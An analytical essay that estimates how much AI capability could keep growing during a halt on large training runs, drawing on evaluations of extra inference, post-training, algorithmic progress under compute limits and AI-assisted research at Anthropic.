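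How long testers let a model run affects where a halt would freeze capability. Suppose governments agreed to stop training once a model could do hacking tasks that take an expert ten hours. The frontier models AISI tested would be well below that limit, at 2 hours, if they were given 2.5 million tokens, but already over it with 50 million. The same problem would affect AI Futures Project's idea of a ceiling on the test score of any model that companies use for AI research. Davidson and colleagues suggest a "safety buffer", which means introducing protective measures at a lower level of capability than the one people think is dangerous. Going by AISI's numbers, the buffer for hacking would need to be wide, perhaps a factor of seven in task length, unless testers pay for very long runs.

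Real gains would also continue during a training halt. Customers got less than a third of Anthropic's computing in early 2026, so if a halt moved all of it to them, each long task could have about three times the tokens. Since twenty times the tokens gave seven times the horizon, three times the tokens should give roughly double, and the models in use could then handle hacking tasks about twice as long. This rough estimate extrapolates from one kind of task and assumes that customers would spend all the extra computing on harder work. The gain could also happen only once, because the company can move its existing chips only once. Cheaper inference from better software would add to it more gradually.

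Better scaffolds would also improve performance somewhat. Builders now have to adapt to a new model every few months, and a halt would give them a year or more with the same one. The evidence so far suggests gains of several points on tests where models still have room to improve, and larger gains for models that current scaffolds serve badly. Little can be said about gains on the hardest work, because the tests that would measure them are nearly saturated. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) acknowledged this problem with its own tasks early in the year.

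Premise 3 doesn't hold exactly, but the gains from these sources look limited next to those from new models. The more serious problem for a halt is that existing models may already be much more capable than their published scores suggest.

Anyone with access to a model, including criminals, can pursue these gains, and a rule about training would not stop them. A developer could limit the tokens each customer may use on one task, as a partial deployment halt aimed at the longest and most worrying jobs. The limit would be imprecise, because the 30 million tokens that a model needed to finish AISI's simulated network attack would also be enough for one to two dozen routine software repairs at Kimi K3's rate. An attacker could also divide the work between several accounts.

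## Gains from further training of existing models

Besides giving an existing model better tools or more running time, a developer can change its weights through further fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. A halt on pretraining alone would allow this, as would a wider halt with a computing threshold above the size of these runs. Whether Premise 2 holds, that dangerous capabilities can come only from new large training runs, depends on how much a developer could gain this way.

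### What the extra training changes

A model repairs the bakery's till program correctly about three times in ten. After reinforcement learning on thousands of other faulty programs that come with tests, it might succeed six times in ten on a till program it has never seen. Fine-tuning on good repairs by people or by a stronger model could also raise the rate.

It is still unsettled whether such training teaches new skills or only draws out latent ones. To test this, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, used reinforcement learning to train two small published models, Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT, on 48,000 mathematics problems. They counted how many problems each model solved in one try and how many it solved at least once in 1,024 tries. The second count includes rare successes, since a model that solves a problem once in a thousand tries on average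 has about a 64% chance of solving it at least once in 1,024.

Training most often raised the share of problems the models solved in one try and lowered the share they solved at least once in many tries, especially in mathematics. The models became more reliable on problems they could sometimes solve, but lost some that they had solved only rarely. On BoxNet, a reasoning task where the Qwen model seldom succeeded before this training, both shares rose, from 3.8% to 9.9% in one try and from 34% to 51% in 1,024 tries.

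Cheng and colleagues explain both results by separating the choice of a strategy from its execution. In an idealised version of reinforcement learning, the trained model keeps only a set S of strategies, those that worked most widely on similar training problems, and their relative probabilities don't change. If π₀ is the probability before training and M is the set of strategies that work on a new problem, training changes the chance of choosing a strategy in M from π₀(M) to π₀(S ∩ M) / π₀(S).

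The same training can make a model better at one kind of work and worse at another. Suppose a model chooses strategy A 10% of the time, B 10% and C 80%, and training eliminates C. On a problem that only A can solve, the chance of choosing correctly rises from 10% to 50%. On a problem that only C can solve, it falls from 80% to zero. In the experiments, mathematics training improved both models at mathematics, but on many other subjects it improved one model and worsened the other. Fine-tuning on 40,000 solutions from a larger Qwen model did more damage, and made Gemma worse at everything tested outside mathematics.

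The strategies fit this account fairly well. Over 240 questions, with 16 answers to each, the trained Qwen model used an average of 2.66 strategies per question and the untrained one used 3.24. About one in eight of the trained model's answers used a strategy that appeared in none of the untrained model's 16 answers to the same question. This is weak evidence that training produced new strategies, because a strategy the untrained model uses 5% of the time will be missing from 16 answers about 44% of the time.

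If reinforcement learning mostly changes which strategies a model picks, the gains have a limit, but that limit could be far above present performance on tasks where the model rarely picks a strategy that works. The experiments also used little training by frontier standards. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on these methods, predicts that the view that further training only draws out abilities a model already has will hold for light training recipes but not for frontier models, which get far more training.

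Reinforcement learning also makes longer reasoning more useful. OpenAI's launch chart for o1, its first reasoning model, suggests that the training helped somewhat at a fixed length of reasoning, but helped much more by enabling the model to benefit from reasoning about 30 times as long. Some of the apparent gain from a larger inference budget therefore comes from training.

### How small the runs are

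Davidson and colleagues found that the techniques they surveyed typically take under 1% of the compute used in the original training run, and many take under 0.1%. At those rates, fine-tuning a model that took 10²⁶ operations to train would typically take under 10²⁴ operations, and with many techniques under 10²³. A halt that applied only above 10²⁵ operations, the figure in the EU's AI Act, would not cover any of these runs.

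Their figure dates from 2023, and reinforcement learning now uses much more computing. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), pretraining the base model took 2,664,000 GPU hours (a GPU hour is one chip running for one hour), and post-training the first release took 5,000. DeepSeek then built its reasoning model R1 on the same base, using 147,000 GPU hours for reinforcement learning, about 29 times as much as for the first release's post-training. xAI reportedly used about as much computing for reinforcement learning on Grok 4 in 2025 as for pretraining it.

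| Further training | Share of pretraining | The same share of a 10²⁶ run |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, first release | 0.2% | 2 × 10²³ |
| Typical fine-tuning in 2023 | Under 1% | Under 10²⁴ |
| Reinforcement learning for DeepSeek-R1 | About 5% | 5 × 10²⁴ |
| Reinforcement learning for Grok 4, as reported | About 100% | 10²⁶ |

The table treats shares of chip time as shares of operations, which is only roughly right, because chips usually do fewer operations per hour in reinforcement learning than in pretraining.

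On the same assumption, R1's reinforcement learning comes to about 1.7 × 10²³ operations, since DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴. That is somewhat over the 10²³ limit that MIRI's draft treaty sets for further training of existing models. The post-training of the first release comes to about 6 × 10²¹, which the draft would allow without approval. So the draft's limits are about right for the methods of early 2025, though a more efficient R1 would fit under them.

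Developers rarely get further training right in one run. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a fully open model, describes running each stage several times to find good settings, because post-training theory is less developed than pretraining theory. For fine-tuning, the team tried four settings at once, each on 256 chips for 36 hours, which comes to about 9,000 GPU hours per run and 37,000 in total. Single experiments on how to scale up reinforcement learning can now take between 10,000 and 100,000 GPU hours, according to the same textbook. A company that was not pretraining models would have plenty of chips for this work.

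### One model, months apart

In 2024 METR measured how much further training had improved GPT-4. OpenAI gave it the raw pretrained model and the versions released in March and June 2023. METR tested all three in the same simple scaffold on 195 tasks, such as repairing a broken server, building a small website and answering hard science questions using a browser. The raw model succeeded on about 5% of the tasks and the June version on about 30%, a gain METR reports as 26 points. Replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in METR's best scaffold produced a gain of about the same size.

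METR then tried to improve on the June version without changing the weights that produced its actions. It added tools, rewrote the prompts, and had a second model, fine-tuned on 8,947 human ratings, choose the best of eight proposed actions at each step. Success rose from 30% to 38%, but each figure had a margin of error of about six points, so the increase was not statistically significant. METR concluded that it might not be easy to improve dramatically on a competently fine-tuned model, but still expected substantial room for improvement.

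The 26 points probably overstate the gains still possible under a halt. METR spent only a day or two on prompts for the raw model, and no company would leave a frontier model in that state. The relevant measure is how much a model improves after its first release, which METR's own eight points probably understate. METR could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's public service, which allowed training by imitation but gave no access to the weights, and the tasks were weighted heavily towards answering questions.

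Claude Mythos Preview is a more recent case, in which the starting point was already a finished frontier model. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that the model completed The Last Ones, the simulated attack on a company network, in 3 of 10 attempts and got through 22 of the 32 steps on average. It could not complete Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on industrial control systems, and got stuck in the office computers on the way to those systems.

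Anthropic then gave AISI a newer checkpoint, a later saved copy of the model's weights. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that this checkpoint completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower, which no model had finished before, in 3 of 10. AISI concluded that later versions of the same model can change estimates of frontier capability without a new release. Anthropic also gave the newer checkpoint to its partners, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*.

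Ten attempts per checkpoint is a small sample. If the two checkpoints were equally good and nine of their twenty attempts at The Last Ones succeeded, the newer one would have six or more of those successes nearly one time in five. The Cooling Tower result makes luck a less likely explanation. AISI didn't say what Anthropic had changed, although further training is the obvious candidate.

OpenAI may have kept improving one base model for much longer. According to Scher, the lead author of MIRI's draft treaty, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in an interview that the company was on "the same underlying pretrain" from GPT-4o in spring 2024 until December 2025. Scher matches the end of that period to GPT-5.2. OpenAI released its first reasoning models and GPT-5 during that period, so about twenty months of its progress would have come without a new pretraining run.

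This is the best evidence that a halt on pretraining could leave a company plenty to do, but OpenAI may have done work that such a halt would forbid. GPT-5.2's knowledge runs to August 2025, eleven months later than GPT-5.1's, so some outsiders think OpenAI had already changed the base model. If OpenAI instead trained the old base on newer text, that might also count as pretraining under a halt.

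OpenAI eventually went back to pretraining. In spring 2026 Brockman described a coming model as a new base with "maybe two years worth of research" behind it (Kantrowitz, in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*). The model was code-named Spud and later released as GPT-5.5. He expected it to solve much harder problems and understand instructions better. This suggests that the old base no longer offered as much, though a company can have other reasons to replace one. Scher points out that newer bases are cheaper to run. If a model costs $250 million a month to serve and a new one costs 40% less, switching saves $100 million in the first month, which might cover most or all of the cost of the new training run.

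### SaferAI's forecast

In *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements* (March 2024), Lifland, Becker and Campos tried to estimate how fast such gains accumulate. They did the work for SaferAI, which assesses AI risk, because anyone judging the danger of published or stolen weights has to allow for what people will add to them later.

They took the compute-equivalent gains that Davidson and colleagues had collected, added more, and adjusted each to reflect an "average task", because papers tend to report the tests on which a technique does well. Their list covers prompting, tools and scaffolds as well as fine-tuning, so the result includes some gains that are available without changing a model's weights.

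Techniques that do the same job don't add up fully, and the forecast depends heavily on the discount for this. By October 2023 the running totals for the five types of technique were 169 for better training data, 161 for choosing among solutions, 45 for prompting, 44 for scaffolding and 16 for tools. Multiplied together, these come to about 860 million. Lifland and colleagues instead ranked them from largest to smallest and raised each to a shrinking power:

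total gain = C₀ × C₁^M × C₂^(M²) × C₃^(M³) × C₄^(M⁴)

They set M, the constant for how well the types combine, at 0.6. The total then comes to about 45,000.

The trend through their estimates is a factor of ten a year. By their figures, GPT-4 took about ten times as much training compute as GPT-3.5, so a model with frozen pretraining would in effect gain an increase of that size every year. Other defensible values of M give factors from 4 to 40.

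Lifland and colleagues asked readers not to take the number too seriously, and they were right to, since M is a guess. The compute used for enhancements also rose over the period, which makes the trend look steeper than it would with a fixed amount of compute. The trend also doesn't follow a single model. Researchers tried new techniques on newer and larger models, which hides any slowdown in gains on an old one. Lifland and colleagues do expect returns to diminish, and doubt that any enhancement could make GPT-2 program as well as GPT-4. However, their list ends before reasoning models appeared, so it misses the largest gain of the following two years.

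### How much is left

Scher thinks nobody can put an upper limit on what today's models could do. As a test, Scher considers the claim that a strong team, given four years and a tenth of the compute used for pretraining, could get today's best models to automate 95% of current AI research tasks. Scher expects most people who worry about AI risk to disbelieve this, but sees no way to disprove it. Companies replace their models within months, so nobody works on one for long, and the tasks people care about change every couple of years. Scher thinks the last language models that researchers fully explored were the BERT family, from 2018, because thousands of people spent years on them.

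Scher considers it plausible that a few years and thousands of independent efforts would get current models to do almost all of today's AI research. If so, most of the danger could come from models that already exist when a halt on new pretraining begins.

Other researchers think reinforcement learning has already produced most of the easy gains. Models now practise programming and mathematics on a huge scale, so they are probably close to what their weights allow on that kind of work. There may be more room for improvement in messy work that no program can score, such as running a shop, but a model's results on practised tasks give a rough idea of how well it could do there with more effort. These researchers also report that when current models fail on a difficult bug, the cause usually looks like poor understanding, which a better prompt won't fix. METR's eight points fit this view, though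 they come from a much older model.

Scher is right that nobody has measured the limit, but that alone doesn't make a very high limit likely. The better argument for large untapped gains is that they existed before and most people missed them. GPT-4o's base model was in use for months before anyone outside the laboratories saw how much reinforcement learning could improve such a model. The estimate from practised tasks is also less reliable than it sounds, because it assumes that skill carries over from one kind of work to another, and in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues it often didn't.

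What would help to settle the dispute is a curve. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) found that a model's success rate during reinforcement learning follows an S-shape when plotted against the logarithm of compute. It rises slowly, then quickly, then levels off:

success rate = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R₀ is the starting rate, A is the ceiling, C is the compute used so far, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets the steepness. Suppose R₀ is 20%, A is 60%, C_mid is 10,000 GPU hours and B is 1. The model reaches 40% after 10,000 hours, 50% after 30,000 and 56% after 90,000. Tripling the compute again would add less than three percentage points.

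The researchers who think the reserve is nearly gone are in effect claiming that frontier models are on the flat part of this curve. Companies could check that against their own training records. Scher's argument is mostly about A, which a new method could raise, and the curve would give little evidence about that. The curve can also mislead about other subjects, since Cheng and colleagues found that how well such curves predict later results varies with the training mixture and the kind of test.

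To learn about A, researchers would have to hold a base model fixed and keep inventing ways to improve it. Lifland and colleagues proposed a simple version, running every combination of known enhancements on the same base model and recording raw scores on tests of dangerous abilities. A more informative version would give a good team a year and a large budget to apply 2026 methods to a base model published in 2024, such as DeepSeek-V3. If the improved model came close to the best models of 2026, most of the progress since 2024 would have been available without new pretraining, and a halt limited to pretraining would be weak. If it remained far below them, premise 2 would look much stronger.

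Until somebody runs that test, anyone designing a halt would be safer assuming that a good base model has at least a year of useful gains left. The halt would then have to cover reinforcement learning and fine-tuning, with a compute limit far below the one for pretraining. Inspectors could enforce that limit on a few large companies, whose runs need many chips, but it would be harder to enforce on everyone who has downloaded a published model. At DeepSeek's assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, the reinforcement learning that produced R1 would cost about $294,000.

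## Research progress while large training runs are stopped

If a halt covered further training as well as pretraining, no company could start a large run of any kind, but researchers could still develop ideas and run small experiments. Premise 2 then depends on whether they could find better training methods without large runs, because a better method lets a small run reach a capability that used to need a large one.

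### Effective compute

Algorithmic progress is the gain from better methods. Researchers measure it by how much less computing a run needs to reach a given capability, and they combine it with physical computing in a single figure:

effective compute = training compute × efficiency of the method

If a company's methods are five times as efficient as last year's, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP has an effective compute of 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, measured against last year's methods.

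In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Anson Ho's best guess is that efficiency rises about tenfold a year across pretraining and later training, with an 80% interval of twofold to fiftyfold. The older standard figure, from Ho and colleagues in 2024, was threefold a year for pretraining alone. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) still listed both figures in September, along with a third estimate of 3.5-fold a year for all stages of training.

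The choice of figure matters when setting a threshold. At the threefold annual rate that MIRI's draft treaty assumes, runs small enough to need no approval would reach the level at which its ban is meant to hold AI capabilities in a little over four years. At a tenfold annual rate, they would reach it in two.

Some estimates are much higher. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks the least computing needed to reach each level of capability and finds that it halves about every two months. That is a good measure of how fast others can catch up with the frontier, but a weaker measure of how fast the frontier moves, since a follower can take shortcuts such as training on a stronger model's answers.

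All these numbers are shaky because companies rarely disclose how much computing they used to train a model. GPT-5, for example, came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. Taken literally, that comparison implies a fivefold gain per month, or 5¹² (about 244 million) per year. The 2024 estimate also assumed that all companies had equally good methods at any given date, which is false, and Ho accepts that the true rate might therefore be as much as nine times slower.

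The physical compute used for training has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, according to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. Better methods would then supply about 40% of the growth in effective compute, counted in doublings, if they multiply it threefold a year, and about 60% if they multiply it tenfold. A limit on the size of training runs removes the growth that comes from physical compute, and the rest continues only if researchers can keep finding better methods without bigger runs.

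### Cheap experiments and expensive tests

Many of the methods behind today's models came from small experiments. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) listed 36 pretraining innovations used in the open models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and added up the compute used for the experiments in each original paper. The experiments in the 2017 transformer paper used about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP and ran on one machine with eight chips. Sixteen H100s could repeat those experiments in less than an hour. Nine of the 36 innovations needed almost no FLOP because they are faster ways of doing the same arithmetic, though testing some of them took a lot of hardware.

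About half of the innovations would have been possible with no more computing than was used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. About half would also have been possible on eight H100s, half the number that MIRI's draft treaty would let people keep outside a monitored facility. Barnett, who works at MIRI, concludes that limits on computing alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. This is a good argument for the draft's separate ban on research.

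Barnett's totals leave out failed experiments, and often the later work that showed a method still helped in a large model. They also cover only pretraining and only openly published models. But researchers short of chips would presumably run smaller experiments and abandon bad ideas sooner. The trend is the more serious problem for the view that experiments need little compute. Excluding innovations that needed almost no FLOP, the compute used to develop each one has grown about 2.5-fold a year, and at that pace the typical innovation would take about 10²⁴ FLOP by 2028.

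The argument for large runs is that a method can save far more computing in a big run than in a small one. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this by training small language models with and without the main innovations of the past decade. Together, the innovations cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying their separate effects would have given 21.7, so the gains overlap. Both figures are far below the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues had estimated for 2012 to 2023.

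Gundlach and colleagues then compared transformers with LSTMs, the kind of network that transformers replaced, in runs of different sizes. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much computing as the transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extending this trend to the size of typical notable runs in 2023, they estimated that switching from LSTMs to early transformers reduced the computing needed by a factor of 352. A better way of dividing computing between a larger model and more training text contributed another factor of 3.7, and everything else they counted contributed 2.6. The product is about 3,360, and the 2024 estimate is 6.5 times as large.

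If future methods behave like the transformer, researchers confined to small runs would lose most of the benefit of a new method and might not notice that it was useful. Gundlach and colleagues warn that limits on computing, including regulatory ones, could therefore slow algorithmic progress substantially. Small runs also often make a method look better than it is. Alex Paino, who helped to pretrain OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has said that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale" (quoted by Epoch AI).

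The factor of 352 is uncertain. Gundlach and colleagues extended the trend from the experiments to runs around 100,000 times larger, an extrapolation Ho calls heroic. Their list of innovations also stops in 2023, before most of the work on reinforcement learning.

The history of the transformer supports both studies, so they conflict less than they seem to. Its inventors found it with very little computing by today's standards, and only much larger runs showed how valuable it was. A halt on large runs would probably leave researchers able to invent new methods but worse at telling which ones to keep. How much worse depends on the limit. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP is about 75 times the size that Gundlach and colleagues take as typical of 2023, so the draft treaty's ban would still allow fairly large tests with the inspectors' permission.

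Improving training data may depend less on large runs. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so a tenfold yearly gain implies a millionfold difference in efficiency between them. Ho doubts that design changes could explain so much, since the two models have fairly similar designs. He thinks much of the gain came from filtering training text and having models write some of it. Companies could keep doing both during a training halt, using the models they already have. They would still need some training runs to test whether the new data was better, but perhaps not very large ones.

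### When computing grows more slowly

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked out what would happen to METR's time horizon if a company's computing grew more slowly. In their model, training compute and experiments both matter, and the horizon grows as follows:

growth in horizon = γ × (growth in training compute + (λ/β) × growth in experiment compute)

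Growth is measured in doublings per year. γ is how strongly the horizon responds to effective compute, λ is how much extra experiments help, and β is how quickly new ideas get harder to find. From 2019 to 2025, the horizon doubled about every seven months, while computing for research and development also grew at a steady rate. If the model is right, the two growth rates are proportional, so halving the growth rate of computing would make the horizon double every fourteen months.

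Whitfill and colleagues checked one part of this on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, each of which has models of several sizes trained with the same methods. The horizon rose with training compute at a similar rate in both families, though it flattened somewhat at the highest compute levels. They don't consider the check decisive, and other models of progress would predict the same pattern.

They then applied the model to OpenAI's 2025 projection of its computing, in which growth slows from about 2028. An AI that completes month-long tasks half the time would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay would be seven years. The expected slowdown had not begun by November 2026, when Epoch AI's *Our latest work* put growth in computing spending at threefold a year for OpenAI and fourfold for Anthropic.

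The model assumes that only a shortage of computing for experiments holds back new methods, so more or better researchers would make no difference. This strong assumption rules out what Whitfill and colleagues call a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve their own methods faster and faster on a fixed stock of chips. They say the forecast holds only until such a process begins, if it ever does.

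Within those limits, the equation gives different results for two kinds of halt. In their rough calibration, Cunningham and colleagues assume that methods have improved at about the same rate as research inputs have grown, which makes λ/β equal to 1. Under that assumption, a rule that fixed the size of training runs while compute for experiments kept growing would halve the growth of the horizon. If the rule also stopped compute for experiments from growing, progress would continue for a while but slow towards zero, because each new idea would be harder to find than the one before.

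### A rule for labour and computing

In practice, people matter as well as chips. A rule of thumb from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt gives weight to both:

speed of algorithmic progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research computing^0.45

The exponents add up to 1, so doubling both inputs doubles the speed. Doubling the computing alone raises it by about 37%.

If a regulator makes a company give up 60% of its research computing but the company keeps all its researchers, it develops new methods at about 66% of its old speed (0.4^0.45 ≈ 0.66). If it keeps only a tenth of its research computing, the speed falls to about 35% (0.1^0.45 ≈ 0.35).

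If ordinary progress multiplies efficiency by ten each year, the smaller cut would reduce that factor to about 4.6 and the tenfold cut to about 2.3. Neither cut would stop research, because researchers who lose chips can drop their least promising experiments and think harder about the others. Both estimates assume that the amount of research labour stays the same, which holds for human researchers but not for AI agents that run on the same chips.

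Greenblatt's exponents can also replace the assumption about labour in the forecast by Whitfill and colleagues, whose appendix has a sketch of a version that includes researchers. If λ/β is again 1, and labour and computing have been growing equally fast, then halving the growth rate of computing alone slows the horizon's growth to about 64% of its old rate, instead of 50%.

The exponents are judgements, and the evidence on whether researchers can make up for missing chips is mixed. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) fitted two economic models to data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. In one model, labour and computing were substitutes, so more of one can readily make up for less of the other. In the other, which allowed for the growing size of frontier experiments, they were complements, so each is of little use without the other.

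If computing and research labour are complements, the 35% figure is too optimistic about what researchers could achieve, because a team with almost no computing can't do much by thinking harder. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), however, argues that there is a good chance a shortage of computing would not hold back AI-driven research until late in the process. The rule is most trustworthy for modest cuts in computing, which are closer to conditions that companies have experienced, so the 66% figure deserves more confidence than the 35% figure.

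The rule also covers only the search for better methods. *My picture of the present in AI* points out that algorithmic progress is only one component of AI progress, and companies also need computing power to train the models that use the new methods.

### Why a tenfold cut may do more

An estimate made with AI Futures Project's forecasting model includes that second need. In that estimate, a company whose research and development computing was cut to a tenth would progress about 6 times more slowly, with an 80% interval from 3.5 to 8. Greenblatt's rule gives a slowdown of only about 2.8 times for the same cut (10^0.45 ≈ 2.8).

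The two figures measure different things. In the AI Futures estimate, the cut applies equally to the compute used for experiments, for running AI researchers, and for the final training of frontier models. Capability depends on the effective compute built up in the company's best model, and new methods improve only the training that comes after them.

Right after the cut, the company trains with a tenth of the computing and the same methods, so capability grows ten times more slowly. The pace then partly recovers as methods improve. But to reach any given capability on so few chips, the company needs better methods than it would otherwise have needed, and each further improvement is harder to find. After the recovery, the slowdown settles at roughly:

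slowdown = r^(1/(1+β)) × 10^(β/(1+β))

In this formula, r is how much the cut slows research itself, and β is again how quickly ideas get harder to find. If ideas never got harder to find, β would be zero and the slowdown would equal r. If they got harder extremely quickly, better methods could not make up for any of the lost computing, and the slowdown would be the full factor of ten. With the 2.8 from Greenblatt's rule as r and an invented β of 1.5, the formula gives 2.8^0.4 × 10^0.6, or about 6. So counting the training runs could explain most of the gap between the two figures, even if both sides agreed entirely about research.

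The estimate falls to about 5 if the cut comes two years before AI fully automates coding, when human researchers still do more of the work and chips matter a little less.

The estimate is probably too low for a real cut, for two reasons. It compares the company with one whose computing is frozen at its present level, while real companies are adding chips quickly. It also treats training as one continuous run that never restarts, but a company that needed a new base model would have to train it from scratch on a tenth of the chips.

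### Stopping the runs or stopping the experiments

Halting only large runs would cut computing by far less than tenfold. Calero estimates that final training runs use about a tenth of research and development computing, based mainly on one company. Cunningham and colleagues report similar shares for Chinese companies and for the Olmo 3 models. If the other nine tenths went on as before, researchers would keep all the computing they use for experiments, and might gain some. Epoch AI noted that if computing grew more slowly, companies could keep enlarging their training runs for a year or two by giving them a bigger share of the chips and running fewer or smaller experiments. A halt on training runs would instead free chips for experiments. Moving the idle tenth to experiments would give researchers about 11% more computing for them and, by Greenblatt's rule, make the search for methods about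 5% faster.

The table applies the rule to four versions of a halt. The last column shows how long it would be before a run of 10²² FLOP could match what a run of 10²⁴ FLOP could do at the start of the halt, assuming that efficiency normally rises tenfold a year.

| What the halt does | Computing for experiments | Speed of finding new methods | Years for the small run to match the large one |
|---|---|---|---|
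| Stops final runs and leaves those chips idle | Unchanged | 100% | 2 |
| Stops final runs and lets those chips do experiments | 11% more | 105% | 1.9 |
| Also cuts computing for experiments by 60% | 40% left | 66% | 3 |
| Also cuts computing for experiments tenfold | 10% left | 35% | 5.6 |

The first two rows probably overstate the pace. Some of the experiments are large training runs whose models are never released. A halt with a FLOP threshold would also stop the biggest of these, including the tests that show which methods still work at scale. That loss could be substantial if Gundlach and colleagues are right about the past, or small if most recent gains have come from better data.

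During a halt on all training, better methods would not improve any model straight away, but companies could save them for the first run afterwards. If the halt covered only runs above a size limit, companies could use better methods at once in smaller runs, so the limit would have to keep falling to stop capability from rising. If methods improved at the ordinary pace, the limit would have to fall tenfold every year. If the halt also cut computing for experiments by nine tenths, the limit would have to fall a little more than twofold a year.

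## Deployed models as AI researchers, and how much delay each halt buys

The estimates so far have mostly treated research labour as fixed, which is realistic for people because they take years to train. But a deployed model can also do research, and a company with enough chips can start thousands more copies of it in an afternoon. A halt on large training runs would not affect those copies, so the company could keep using them for research and add more as fast as it could get chips.

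### How one model helps to build the next

Suppose a researcher suspects that dropping near-identical web pages from the training text would make a model learn faster. Without an AI agent, she might spend a week writing the filtering code, training several small models with and without the filter, restarting runs that crash overnight, and comparing the results. With an agent, she describes the idea, and the agent writes the code, launches the runs, notices crashes and drafts the comparison while she decides what to try next. The runs still take as long on the chips, but she can now test perhaps four ideas a week.

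Some of those ideas go into the next model. If that model is better at programming and spotting faulty experiments, it takes over more of the work, and the model after it comes sooner. The extreme form of this loop is full recursive self-improvement, in which models build their successors with no human help. Anthropic is well short of that, although its staff already run tens of thousands of agents.

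A halt on all training would break the loop, because no better model would arrive to take over more of the work. The existing model would keep helping, but its help would stop growing. If methods improve tenfold a year, a limit on the size of runs has to fall tenfold each year to keep capability constant. If agents doubled that pace to tenfold every six months and sustained it, the limit would have to fall a hundredfold each year. The tenfold figure dates from February 2026, so it already includes whatever help the models of that time gave.

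### How strong the loop is

The best evidence comes from inside one company. Between August and October 2026, a small METR team spent 11 weeks studying how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. The team examined performance data on released and unreleased models, records of training compute and staffing, and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speedup. It tentatively guessed that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the present acceleration, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025.

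Both numbers are uncertain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how the tests are analysed, and drops to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Tasks with clear answers are also the kind that models practise most. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers, and according to METR much of this evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways. Outsiders therefore have to take the 80% figure largely on trust.

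The loop may have become important some months earlier. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. METR also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) combined METR's two figures into an estimate that AI assistance makes Anthropic's overall progress about 1.7 times as fast as its historical rate. Presumably they counted in doublings, since 80% of a doubling is a factor of 2^0.8, or about 1.74.

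They stress that this is a much bigger effect than making each employee 1.7 times as productive, and Greenblatt's rule for labour and computing gives an idea of how much bigger. If better methods account for about 60% of progress and growth in training compute accounts for the rest, methods would have to improve about 2.2 times as fast for overall progress to be 1.7 times as fast. With research computing unchanged, that would take about four times the labour (2.2^(1/0.55) ≈ 4).

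The 1.7 speed-up surprised professional forecasters of AI progress. In August, even the most aggressive of AI Futures Project's model-based forecasts gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. All the forecasters who worked on the update now expect AI that can fully automate AI research to arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. Their biggest single reason is the METR report, so the new date is only about as reliable as METR's estimate.

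Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, thinks 80% is too high. Researchers also need chips for experiments, which are separate from the training compute that METR had ruled out as the cause. If AI lets each researcher try more ideas, a company has a strong reason to buy proportionally more of these chips. After accounting for the added chips, Tadepalli puts AI's share of the acceleration below half.

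An example shows how the share can fall so far. If AI doubles the research labour and the company also doubles its research computing, then by Greenblatt's rule new methods arrive 2^0.55 × 2^0.45 = 2 times as fast. The extra labour alone would have raised the pace by 46%, a little under half of the total gain.

However, the share of the speed-up credited to each input depends on which is counted first, and someone designing a halt needs to know the effect of removing one. If the company stopped using AI but kept the extra chips, the pace in this example would fall from 2 to 1.37, which cancels 63% of the speed-up. If it gave up the extra chips but kept the AI, the pace would fall to 1.46, which cancels 54%. The two percentages add up to more than 100% because each input makes the other more useful. So Tadepalli's argument is a good one for limiting research computing, but it does not show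 that limiting internal use of AI would achieve little.

Public figures also don't clearly show whether Anthropic's research computing grew faster than before. Its spending on computing rose about fourfold a year from 2023 to 2026, but that steady growth was already part of the old trend, so it cannot explain a change in pace.

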